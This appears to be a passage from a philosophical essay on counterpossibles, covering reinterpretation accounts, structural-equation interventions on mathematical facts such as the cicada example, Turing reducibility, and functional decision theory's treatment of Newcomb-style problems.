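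Barbara Vetter also distinguishes two readings, one about what the speaker's evidence supports and one about what would have happened. A detective has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith, and then learns that Smith was abroad. Asked why she brought in both, she says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." This is true as a report of what her evidence supported, but false as a claim about what would have happened, since Smith would still have been abroad. Kocurek reports that on Vetter's view, counterpossibles can be false on the evidential reading but are all true on the other. Reinterpretation does not require the speaker to be uncertain, so it also covers people who know that nobody can square the circle.

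Kocurek and Jerzak show that their account yields the same logic as impossible worlds for a propositional language with counterfactuals. In such a language, we build sentences from simple ones using "and", "or", "not" and "if it were so", without analysing the simple sentences into names or quantifiers. The rough explanation for the match is that, in the model of Berto and colleagues, an impossible world amounts to a list of which sentences are true, and the list can include "Priya and Quinn are both sad" without including "Priya is sad". An interpretation that gives "and" an unusual meaning can produce the same list at a possible world, so closure fails on both accounts. The accounts diverge in more expressive languages, but we cannot decide between them by arguing about which propositional inferences are valid.

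The natural objection is that reinterpretation changes the subject. Someone who supposes that 2 + 2 is 5 wants to know about numbers, not about a community that uses the numeral "5" differently. Brogaard and Salerno object similarly to paraphrasing "if 2 + 2 were 5, my school teachers would have been wrong" as a claim about what the symbols might have meant. They find it implausible that the sentence has a hidden form that makes it something other than a counterpossible.

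Kocurek answers that shifting an interpretation is different from talking about one. To evaluate "everything is bright", logicians consider different values for a variable, yet the sentence is about the things that are or are not bright and not about variables. He also compares two counterfactuals about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets:

- If intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis would be either true or not true.
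- If intuitionistic logic were correct, the sentence "The continuum hypothesis is either true or not true" would be true.

Both counterfactuals sound false at first, since intuitionists do not accept the law of excluded middle. But if we assume classical logic and keep our actual meanings of "or" and "not", the counterfactual about the hypothesis is true and the one about the sentence is still false, so the two differ in meaning. To hear the counterfactual about the hypothesis as false, we have to change what we ourselves mean by "or" and "not", without making any claim about those words.

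This answers the charge that the account turns counterpossibles into claims about language. A vacuist can still say that "5" does not stand for the number five at the shifted pair, so we have learned nothing about what would follow if 2 + 2 were that number. Kocurek and Jerzak can agree, since without the shift their account gives the vacuist's verdict. The two sides then disagree about which reading people have in mind when they deny that the sick children would have cared.

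Kocurek thinks the theory makes it easier to explain how we know counterpossibles, because considering what a word might have meant is an ordinary ability, whereas it is unclear how anyone discovers which impossible worlds are closest. He grants that the theory is incomplete, because there are a vast number of interpretations and people use only a few reasonable ones. For the van's program, the result depends on which interpretation we choose. If "prime" meant "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5", 91 would count as prime, and a program described as returning "tunnel" for primes would return it for 91. We could also make "f(91) is the tunnel route" true by letting "tunnel" refer to the bridge, but then the van would arrive exactly when it actually does, and we would learn nothing about the tunnel.

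An agent comparing routes therefore has to keep the ordinary meanings of "tunnel", "van" and "arrives". But if the pair still contains the actual world, the computer sends the van over the bridge, whatever "prime" means. To work out when the van would have come out of the tunnel, we need a possible world where it drives through. There are many such worlds, and the new interpretation does not determine which one to use.

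## Changing one mathematical fact and tracing what depends on it

An agent comparing routes needs to know what would change and what would stay the same if its program returned "tunnel". Researchers who study causation face the same question about ordinary events, and many answer it with a graph of what depends on what. They set one variable to a new value, ignore whatever normally determines it, and recalculate only the variables that depend on it. Several philosophers have proposed treating necessary facts, including facts of arithmetic, as variables in such a graph.

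### Structural equations and interventions

*Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) gives a simple causal example. Three variables record whether lightning strikes (L), whether an arsonist drops a match (MD) and whether a forest fire starts (FF), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both sources, the structural equation for the fire is FF = min(L, MD). If either source is enough, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). Conditions outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, determine the values of L and MD.

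An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value. Suppose that lightning struck the wet forest, the arsonist dropped his match and a fire started. If we set MD to 0, then FF = min(1, 0) = 0, so there would have been no fire without the match. If we instead set FF to 0, we delete the equation for FF, and L and MD stay at 1, so we do not conclude that the lightning would have missed. Each equation therefore has a direction, which an ordinary equals sign does not show.

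This gives a definite answer to Goodman's question about the match. We keep the match dry because its dryness does not depend on whether Ann strikes it, and we recalculate whether it lights because that does. But this only moves the circularity that troubled Goodman, because the equation for lighting already specifies what would happen under each combination of conditions, and somebody has to know that before drawing the graph.

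Jonathan Schaffer (2016) and Alastair Wilson (2018) extend structural equations from causes to grounds, the facts in virtue of which other facts hold. In *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Dohrn describes Wilson's model of Socrates and {Socrates}, the set whose only member is Socrates. Let C be 1 if Socrates exists and E be 1 if the set exists. The set exists because Socrates does, so the equation is E = C.

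- If we set C to 0, E becomes 0. Without Socrates there would have been no set.
- If we set E to 0, we delete the equation, and C stays at 1. Without the set, Socrates would still have existed.

Facts about possible worlds can't produce this difference, because Socrates and the set exist at exactly the same worlds. The closest possible worlds without the set therefore also lack Socrates. Wilson's model gives a different result because the intervention removes the set but leaves Socrates, which is impossible.

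James Woodward, whose theory of causal explanation relies on interventions, sets stricter limits on them. According to Dohrn, Woodward requires that we be able to describe an intervention coherently, and he holds that nobody can intervene on a mental property without also intervening on the underlying physical facts. By that standard, nobody could remove the set and leave Socrates in place. The equations can be solved whether or not the intervention is possible, so anyone who extends the method to impossible interventions has to explain why its results still mean something.

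### If 13 had been divisible by 2

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) apply the method to numbers to understand how a mathematical fact can help explain a physical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their project as parallel to Wilson's.

The main example comes from Alan Baker's *Are There Genuine Mathematical Explanations Of Physical Phenomena?* Two subspecies of North American periodical cicada have life cycles of 13 and 17 years. Ecological conditions restrict the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas' predators have cycles too. A cicada with a 14-year cycle could meet a two-year predator every time it emerged. A 13-year cicada meets one at most every second time it emerges, or once every 26 years. Prime cycles therefore reduce the number of meetings, and evolution favours them.

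Baron and colleagues think that if this is a real explanation, then this counterfactual should be true: if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles. They evaluate the counterfactual as follows.

1. Hold fixed the correspondence between the natural numbers and the lengths of cicada life cycles in years.
2. Suppose that 2 × 6 is 13. With all of ordinary arithmetic in place, 2 × 6 is also 12, which is a contradiction. So hold less arithmetic fixed and try again, and stop at the largest amount that produces no contradiction. If there are several such amounts, the purpose of the inquiry decides between them.
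3. The result, they say, is to replace multiplication with an operation called multiplication\*. It gives the same outputs as multiplication except that it takes 2 and 6 to 13 instead of 12.
4. Carry this change over to the years. An interval of 13 years now divides into six two-year periods or two six-year periods.
5. Predators with cycles of two or six years now overlap with 13-year cicadas. A 13-year cycle is no longer the best way to avoid predators, so the cicadas do not evolve it.

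The same procedure makes other counterpossibles false. If 12 had had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would have been even worse, but nothing would have changed for cicadas with 13-year cycles. If 13 had had the extra factors 19 and 23, only predators with 19-year or 23-year cycles would have mattered, and the ecological conditions exclude them. In both cases it is false that the cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles.

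In step 1, Baron and colleagues hold fixed only one correspondence between numbers and physical things and let all the others break, because numbers also describe the rest of the physical world. If the others were also held fixed, a change to arithmetic could turn the inverse square law of gravity into an inverse cube law. Galaxies would then not form, and the cicadas in the example would not exist.

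Like Berto and colleagues, they think Williamson's argument from 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1 holds too much arithmetic fixed. They admit that it is less clear which fact to drop here than when we suppose that a man had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one, but they regard both as the same kind of decision.

They also don't think that we merely change what "13" means. We can suppose that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed, is true, or we can suppose that it is false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but nobody has proved which. If suppositions about impossible mathematics were about words, we would be considering the hypothesis itself in one case and a different use of its name in the other, and we couldn't tell which was which. This is a good objection to the claim that people *always* reinterpret words in such cases, but it doesn't show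 that reinterpretation would give wrong verdicts about cicadas.

### Whether the change stays local

Baron and colleagues compare the change to a "surgical strike" on 13 that leaves the rest of number theory standing. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that it does not. She uses three ordinary products that multiplication\* is supposed to preserve, 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 4 = 12, and works out 2 × 2 × 3 in two ways. With brackets added, her calculation is:

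- 2 ×\* (2 ×\* 3) = 2 ×\* 6 = 13
- (2 ×\* 2) ×\* 3 = 4 ×\* 3 = 12

She concludes that 12 would be 13. This follows only if multiplication obeys the associative law, which says that the result does not depend on how we group the numbers. Multiplication\* is consistent as a table of inputs and outputs, and a defender can avoid the contradiction by giving up the associative law.

But giving it up supports Kasirzadeh's larger complaint that changing one mathematical fact breaks others. She points out that the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation also fails, since 12 and 13 now both come from two 2s and a 3. Multiplication also no longer matches repeated addition, because six twos still add up to 12. So a predator that appears every two years still misses a cicada that emerges in year 13, because it appears in years 12 and 14. To make them meet, as step 5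 requires, we also have to change how years add up.

Baron and colleagues answered part of this objection in advance. They grant that removing one contradiction may lead to another without end, but they say we need to remove only those that bear on the counterfactual. When we suppose that Suzy did not throw a rock at a bottle, we do not work out what went on in her nerves beforehand. Their reply fits how we reason about Suzy, but it does not help with addition, because the counterfactual is about whether a predator with a two-year cycle and a 13-year cicada emerge together.

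In a 2020 paper they suggested holding fixed the general mathematical principles that the altered fact depends on, and letting only what depends on that fact vary. Kasirzadeh replies that her calculation starts from 2, 3 and 4, which come before 12 and 13 when we build up the natural numbers. The conflict therefore arises among facts that this rule tells us to hold fixed.

A graph can produce an answer without resolving such conflicts. Baron and colleagues draw one for the cicadas in which each proposition is 1 if true and 0 if false, and each dependent proposition takes the lowest value of the propositions that feed into it. Three propositions feed into "13 and 17 each have no common factor with 2 or with 3": that 13 is prime, that 17 is prime, and a rule connecting being prime with having no common factors. If we set the proposition about common factors to 0, cut the arrows that lead into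 it and recalculate, "Cicadas evolve life cycles of 13 and 17 years" also becomes 0. The proposition that 13 is prime stays at 1, although 13 is now supposed to share a factor with 2 or 3. This conflict does not show up in the calculation because we have deleted the equation that would have revealed it.

The result also depends on how finely the graph divides the mathematics. If we set "13 is prime" to 0, the cicadas always lose their cycles, whatever the reason why 13 is not prime. Tracing which predators the cicadas would meet gives different answers:

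| Supposition about 13 | Do the cicadas keep the 13-year cycle when we trace the predators? | Do they keep it when we set "13 is prime" to 0? |
|---|---|---|
| It also has the factors 2 and 6 | No | No |
| It also has the factors 19 and 23 | Yes | No |
| Its only factor is 1 | Yes | No |

The last supposition is Kasirzadeh's. A number with only one factor would not be prime, but a cycle of that length would avoid predators even better. Baron and colleagues describe their graph as extremely simplified. A graph with a separate variable for each possible factor could give the answers in the middle column, but we would still need to know which variables to include.

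Kasirzadeh suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication\* because it gives the verdict they wanted. By her count, a world where 13 loses one factor resembles ours more than a world where it gains two, so the closest world where 13 is not prime should be one where the cicadas keep their cycle. She also doubts the verdict about 19 and 23. If 13 were divisible by 23, it might be at least as large as 23, and then the ecological limit of 18 years might shift too. Baron and colleagues say that they assume which counterfactuals are true and look for what must be held fixed to make them true. This is a reasonable way to analyse an explanation we already accept, but an agent that does not yet know the consequences of an action cannot use it to find them.

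### Deciding an undecidable problem

Computability theory supplies a case where mathematics itself limits what a supposition may change. The theory studies which problems an algorithm can decide, where an algorithm is a fully explicit procedure that always ends with the right answer. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, considers three problems that no algorithm can decide:

- **Validity:** is a given sentence of predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", logically valid?
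- **Halting:** will a given program eventually stop on a given input?
- **Arithmetical truth:** is a given sentence about the natural numbers true?

He then compares two counterfactuals. "If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too" seems true, while "if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too" seems false.

Their antecedent is impossible on the usual view. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the validity problem is undecidable. They did so before modern computers existed, so the obstacle was not a lack of technology. Turing's proof concerns abstract computers called Turing machines. It extends to all algorithms through the Church–Turing thesis, according to which Turing machines can decide whatever any algorithm can. Jenny adds that algorithms are abstract objects, which either exist necessarily or could not have existed.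 A god might know which sentences are valid, but not by following an algorithm, because no such algorithm exists.

To compare undecidable problems, Turing imagined a machine with an oracle, a storage device that holds the correct answer to every question about one chosen problem. A problem A is Turing reducible to a problem B if a machine with an oracle for B can decide A. The halting problem is reducible to the validity problem in this sense:

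1. Take any program and any input.
2. An ordinary algorithm can write a sentence of predicate logic to the effect that a machine that starts with this input and follows these rules will eventually stop.
3. The sentence is valid if and only if the program stops on that input.
4. The oracle's answer about the sentence therefore settles whether the program stops.

Arithmetical truth is not reducible to the validity problem, meaning that no machine with a validity oracle can decide which arithmetical sentences are true. If such a machine can decide a set of numbers, some formula of arithmetic defines that set. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of numbers that code true arithmetical sentences.

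The oracle works much like an intervention. We add the answers to one problem without asking where they came from, keep everything that ordinary machines can do, and recalculate which other problems become decidable. If we instead added a Turing machine that decides validity, we would contradict Turing's theorem, and in classical logic every statement would follow. Two mathematicians who use an oracle for the same problem cannot reach different correct answers about what it makes decidable. The cicada example has no comparable check, since two philosophers can both follow the instructions and still repair arithmetic differently.

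Jenny thinks that the discipline needs the truth of such counterfactuals to depend on their content. Martin Davis's textbook introduces the subject with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If vacuism were true, the answer for any undecidable P would be "everything". Reducibility, understood through such counterfactuals, would then hold between any two undecidable problems, and studying it would add nothing to the study of decidability. Jenny appeals to philosophical humility, the principle that philosophers must not conclude that an established science has no subject matter.

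The theorems would hold in any case, because mathematicians state them in terms of oracles, not counterfactuals. Jenny's argument is about the informal idea that the oracle definition is meant to capture. He cites a passage where Hartley Rogers considers two sets and finds the first intuitively reducible to the second. Truth-table reducibility, a narrower definition, doesn't count it as reducible. Turing reducibility does, and Rogers prefers it for that reason. Rogers must therefore have understood reducibility without relying on the oracle definition, and he explains it by saying that a method for calculating the second set would provide a method for calculating the first.

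### Vacuist and sceptical readings

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne (2020) doubt that this shows much about mathematical practice. As Dohrn reports, they observe that Jenny takes none of his *denied* counterfactuals from mathematicians' writings, and that counterpossibles give only a first intuitive criterion of reducibility and play no part in the formal proofs. Both observations seem right, but Davis's question would be a strange one to ask students if he thought that a solution to any undecidable problem would solve all the others.

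Dohrn, who takes no side on vacuism, argues that computability theorists need only the impression that some of these counterfactuals are false. On his account, we accept A □→ C at first sight if an argument that meets the field's standards leads from A to C without using information about whether A is possible. We reject it if such an argument leads from A to not-C and none leads to C. These first impressions correctly sort problems into reducible and irreducible ones, and the oracle definition then replaces the impressions. A false impression can be useful, just as folk physics is false but gives many correct predictions.

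For arithmetical truth, Dohrn assumes that no algorithm turns solutions to some other problem into solutions to this one. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an algorithm could easily turn answers about which arithmetical sentences are *false* into answers about which are true. But he needs the premise only for the validity problem, where it holds. This narrower premise also rules out an algorithm that decides arithmetical truth unaided, since that algorithm could be given the validity answers and ignore them.

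Turing's theorem is harder to exclude under Dohrn's rule. The proof that validity is undecidable meets the standards of the field, and together with the supposition that validity is decidable, it implies everything. Dohrn excludes the theorem because it bears on whether the supposition is possible, but it belongs to the same theory of algorithms as the transformations he keeps. So a vacuist who wants to explain the impressions has to set aside the same result that Jenny does, and both can use the oracle to do it. For an agent that wants to work out consequences, knowing what to set aside and how matters more than whether the resulting conditionals are strictly true.

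Another way to resist such examples is to replace the impossible supposition with a possible one. Peter Tan (2019) argues that scientists use the counterfactual "if diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have been a better conductor" to explain why diamond conducts electricity poorly. Nothing without those bonds would be diamond, so the antecedent is impossible. Dohrn notes that Wilson's extension of the method would not help Tan. If the bonds partly ground the diamond, an intervention that removes the bonds removes the diamond too, just as removing Socrates removes his set. Dohrn suggests talking instead about the matter that is actually diamond. It seems possible that something could have undone the bonds in that matter, and the matter would then have conducted better. He concedes that the replacement may not work for the cicadas, but says that Baron and colleagues do not claim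 to reconstruct what scientists do.

Many of the examples in this dispute come from philosophers, so it would help to know how scientists judge them. In the experimental study *Counterpossibles in science*, researchers gave 86 biologists two counterfactual versions of a well-known biological model, both with antecedents that many philosophers would call metaphysically impossible. Such experiments can show whether and on what basis scientists distinguish between counterpossibles. Jenny and Dohrn both expect experts to make such distinctions but disagree about whether the distinctions match the truth, so these experiments can't settle their disagreement.

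### Choosing the graph

We can often test a causal graph by experiment. If we doubt that the match matters to the fire, we can try to light wet wood with and without one. Kasirzadeh points out that nobody can vary whether 13 is prime, or simulate a world where it is not, so a graph of mathematical dependence needs some other support.

One way to decide which mathematical facts depend on which is to follow the order of a proof. Halpern treats structural equations as encoding the steps of a proof, and he considers why 4373 is a sum of two squares. A direct answer is that 62² + 23² = 4373. A more illuminating one uses Fermat's theorem that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, as 4373 does. We can draw a graph for each proof and then suppose that 4373 had not been prime. In a graph based on Fermat's theorem, we could make "4373 is a sum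 of two squares" depend on 4373 being prime, so the statement would become false. In a graph based on the direct calculation, the statement stays true because 62² and 23² still add up to 4373. Both proofs are sound, so we can't use soundness to choose between the graphs.

Halpern's purpose does not require a single correct graph, because he defines explanation relative to what a particular agent knows. The agent may consider impossible models, such as one in which a 200-digit prime is not prime, and the graph reflects how that agent thinks the facts depend on one another. Baron and colleagues also draw more than one graph to explain why bees build hexagonal cells. Hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter, and one graph connects this fact directly to the bees' behaviour. Another adds a step for what is optimal, so that a change to the general mathematics of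 optimisation affects both bees and cicadas.

With a graph, we can work out when the van would arrive if f(91) were "tunnel", which an ordering of worlds and a new interpretation did not let us do. We set f(91) to "tunnel", leave 7 × 13 = 91 alone, and calculate when a van that takes the tunnel would arrive. Functional decision theory relies on a graph of this kind. But suppose the depot also runs a billing program that adds a surcharge whenever the order number is prime. The van takes the tunnel whether we change only f(91) or change whether 91 is prime, but the customer pays the surcharge only in the second case. Whoever draws the graph has to decide which change the supposition "f(91) had been 'tunnel'" calls for. No experiment can settle this, because nobody can make f(91) come out as "tunnel" and check the bill.

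## Functional decision theory and the supposition of a different output

A rival firm that owns a copy of the van's program can run it on order number 91 and learn in advance which route the van will take. If we suppose that the program had returned "tunnel", we also have to decide whether the rival's copy would have done the same. Functional decision theory (FDT) assumes that it would have. This assumption affects what an agent should do when somebody has already predicted its choice.

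### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the best-known problem of this kind in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states it as follows. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does can affect what is in box B.

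Three theories of choice weigh the two possible states of box B, full and empty, in different ways. In Kocurek's notation, V(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent does a, while P(s || a) is the probability that s would hold if she did a. As before, f is the function she computes and x is the problem she faces. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all the states. Each theory then recommends the action with the highest value:

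- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)
- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** Σ P(s || a) × V(a, s)
- **Functional decision theory (FDT):** Σ P(s || f(x) = a) × V(a, s)

An FDT agent reasons that if f had returned "one box", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and filled box B. If f had returned "two boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left box B empty. With dollars as the measure of value, the two outputs are worth:

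- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- **Two boxes:** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

FDT therefore recommends taking one box. EDT gives the same two figures, because taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full.

A CDT agent reasons that her action has no effect on the contents of the boxes. If she assigns probability p to box B being full, then taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. She therefore takes both. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so it usually leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000.

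EDT and FDT disagree about a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised and that *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses against EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends the agent a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

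Given the letter, paying would show that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying does not remove termites, and both CDT and FDT recommend refusing. When an FDT agent supposes that her function had returned "pay", she changes the circumstances in which the letter would have arrived, but not whether there are termites. FDT therefore needs a way to separate facts that depend on the agent's output from those that only correlate with it.

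### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but we can infer what one will show from what the other shows because they compute the same function. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function, in Yudkowsky and Soares's terminology.

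"Functional Decision Theory" treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written something different if the calculator had shown something else. Coincidence does not create this kind of dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

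Newcomb's predictor has a model of the agent's decision function. In the simplest case, the model always gives the same answer as the agent. When an FDT agent supposes that the function has a different output, she also supposes changes in everything that subjunctively depends on that output, including the prediction, and holds everything else fixed. A CDT agent supposes changes only in what her physical action would cause. The formal version of FDT intervenes on a graph, as in the cicada example, but sets the variable for the function's output instead of the variable for the action.

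If f in fact returns "one box" for x, a conditional that supposes f(x) had been "two boxes" is a counterpossible, because its supposition is impossible, like the supposition that the van's program had returned "tunnel". The agent could still have taken two boxes, because she might have had a different function or a fault in her brain. FDT uses the impossible supposition because that supposition is meant to cover everything that computes f, wherever it is.

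### Whether the output is a constitutive fact

Williamson's rule requires us to hold constitutive facts fixed even when we suppose them false. Whether the output of f is such a fact depends on what we take f to be.

In set theory, a function is a set of input-output pairs. The function f that the van computes contains the pair (91, "bridge"). If we replace this pair with (91, "tunnel"), we get a different set and so a different function. On this view, returning "bridge" for 91 is essential to f, just as having atomic number 79 is essential to gold.

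But we can also identify a decision algorithm with its instructions. The van's program tests whether a number is prime, and its instructions do not mention 91. Someone could know what the program is without knowing its answer for a number with hundreds of digits. Its output for 91 is still necessary, because it follows from the instructions and arithmetic. But if Fine is right that a property can be necessary without being constitutive, the output need not be constitutive. Kocurek allows that some purposes call for this finer notion of an algorithm, on which different algorithms can have the same inputs and outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of both a fixed mathematical function and a collection of rules and methods, and they take no position on what computations ultimately are.

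Williamson thinks that every necessary truth would still hold under every supposition, so his claim about truth is unaffected by whether the output or only the instructions are constitutive. The choice does affect how an agent would reach a contradiction. If the output is constitutive and she already knows it, she reaches a contradiction as soon as she supposes a different one. If only the instructions are constitutive, she has to work through them first. An agent who has not finished deciding may therefore suppose each output in turn without reaching a contradiction.

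This does not protect her for long in Newcomb's problem. The argument for taking one box is short, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an intelligent FDT agent to be almost certain that she will take one. By their account, she still can't compare the options without supposing that f returned "two boxes".

### The calculation if vacuism is true

An example with simple assumptions shows what happens if this agent accepts vacuism and holds every necessary truth fixed. Suppose that:

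- f(x) is in fact "one box", and she is certain of this.
- She considers only two states, box B full and box B empty.
- P(s || f(x) = a) is her probability for the counterfactual "if f(x) had been a, s would have held".
- She is certain that vacuism is true.
- For the output that f really gives, she uses the predictor's 99% accuracy as before.

Since f(x) could not have been "two boxes", vacuism makes two counterfactuals true: "if f(x) had been 'two boxes', box B would have been full" and "if f(x) had been 'two boxes', box B would have been empty". She gives each of them probability 1. The formula then yields:

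- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- **Two boxes:** 1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000

It therefore favours two boxes. If f(x) is in fact "two boxes" and she is certain of that instead, the supposition of one box is the impossible one:

- **One box:** 1 × $1,000,000 + 1 × $0 = $1,000,000
- **Two boxes:** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The formula now favours one box. In both cases it favours the output that f does not give, so an agent who follows it cannot be both certain and right about what she will do.

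The result changes if she is unsure of her output. Let q be her probability that f returns "one box", and assume that the predictor is equally accurate either way. The value of one box is then $1,000,000 − $10,000q, and the value of two boxes is $11,000 + $991,000q. Taking two boxes therefore looks better as she becomes more confident that she will take one, and it overtakes taking one box when q reaches about 98.8%.

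CDT has a similar instability in the problem that gives *Cheating Death in Damascus* its title. Death, a perfect predictor, will wait tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted you will be in. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. If you are sure you will stay, CDT recommends fleeing, and if you are sure you will flee, it recommends staying. The two options are equally good only when your probability of staying is 50.05%. FDT recommends staying, because Death's prediction changes along with your supposed output, so fleeing only wastes a dollar.

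No defender of FDT proposes using probabilities as the vacuist agent does. Her probabilities for full and empty add up to 2, so they are not ordinary probabilities. We could divide both by 2. The impossible option would then be worth $501,000 if it is taking two boxes and $500,000 if it is taking one, and she would prefer one box in either case. But the halves depend on the number of states on her list, not on anything about the predictor. If she divided the empty state into a hundred states by some irrelevant detail, such as the temperature in the room, each of the 101 states would get a probability of 1/101. Taking one box would then be worth only about $9,900 when it is the impossible option, and an agent certain of taking two boxes would prefer two.

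Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, raises a similar difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He notes that in a reductio, mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is a contradiction. If suppositions about f work like this, "FDT is doomed", because contradictory results follow from supposing that FDT had recommended two boxes: Box B would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million and a round square.

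The objection holds only if all suppositions work like those in the proofs, and non-vacuists can accept the proofs without accepting that. The FDT agent wants to set aside her actual output, as Dickson's cyclist sets aside the fact that he cycled, but this does not settle what else she should set aside.

### Changing only the function and its copies

The usual FDT calculation returns if the agent revises much less. Suppose again that f returns "one box". To evaluate two boxes, she can:

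1. Set f(x) to "two boxes" and stop deriving its output from its instructions.
2. Change her action to match, because her body carries out what f returns.
3. Change the output of the predictor's model to match as well.
4. Keep the payoffs, the predictor's 99% accuracy and the rest of arithmetic as they are.
5. Recalculate the contents of box B. It is now full with probability 1%, so two boxes are worth $11,000.

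The figures depend almost entirely on step 3. For an agent who in fact takes one box and knows it, the different policies about what to change give these values:

| What the agent changes | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only her action | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Her function and the predictor's model of it | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Nothing necessary, so that every consequence follows | $990,000 | $1,002,000 |

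The first row gives CDT's verdict. CDT's defenders say that taking two boxes dominates taking one, because it pays $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison changes the agent's action but not the predictor's model of her decision. They compare it to supposing that a working calculator had shown 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum was still 7336. If we instead hold the link between action and prediction fixed, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer. Each choice of what to hold fixed has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot settle which choice is right.

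Schwarz denies that CDT requires us to imagine anything like the broken calculator. He thinks that when we consider what would happen if the agent took one box, we consider a scenario in which her decision function also returns "one box". This scenario is possible, since she could have had a different function. But CDT still holds the prediction fixed when the function changes, and FDT does not.

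FDT also lets the agent give up facts she can see. In a variant due to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. When the agent sees the million in box B, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An FDT agent supposes different outputs of her decision function for the input "box B is full". If that output had been "two boxes", the predictor would probably have left box B empty, and the agent would have seen it empty.

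Suppose that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty box B. Returning "one box" for a full box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Returning "two boxes" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. Schwarz notes that the second calculation can't describe what would happen if she took both boxes after seeing a full box B, because in its most likely scenario she never sees a full box and so never makes that choice.

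William MacAskill gives a harsher example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she wrote you a note saying so. FDT recommends the left box, because if your function had returned "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the action with the best result if you are certain of your circumstances and of what each action would bring.

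Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, replied that we should judge a choice by the probabilities before the prediction. Losing a very good bet does not show that the bet was bad, and someone who always takes the left box saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases.

The disagreement would arise even if the supposition were possible. Demski observes that we get the same recommendation if we describe the problem in advance and compare two possible plans, "take left if there is a bomb" and "take right if there is a bomb". Even a complete theory of counterpossibles would therefore not settle whether an agent should hold fixed what she has seen.

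### Which other computations change

The procedure requires the agent to decide what counts as a copy of her function. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should change all and only the things that subjunctively depend on her output. Their clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. The twins reason the same way in separate rooms, so an FDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

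Real copies are rarely perfect. Soares and Levinstein describe the twin as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm and concede that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms. A later manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* repeats the concession.

If we suppose that the van's program had returned "tunnel" for 91, we should not change another program's answer just because the two programs actually agree. A second program might use the same test for primes but handle the number 1 differently. It returns "bridge" for 91 for the same reason as the van's program, so it seems natural to change its answer too. A third program returns "bridge" for every order number whose digits add up to 10, including 91. Its agreement with the van's program is an accident, like the colour of the pink calculators, so its answer should stay as it is.

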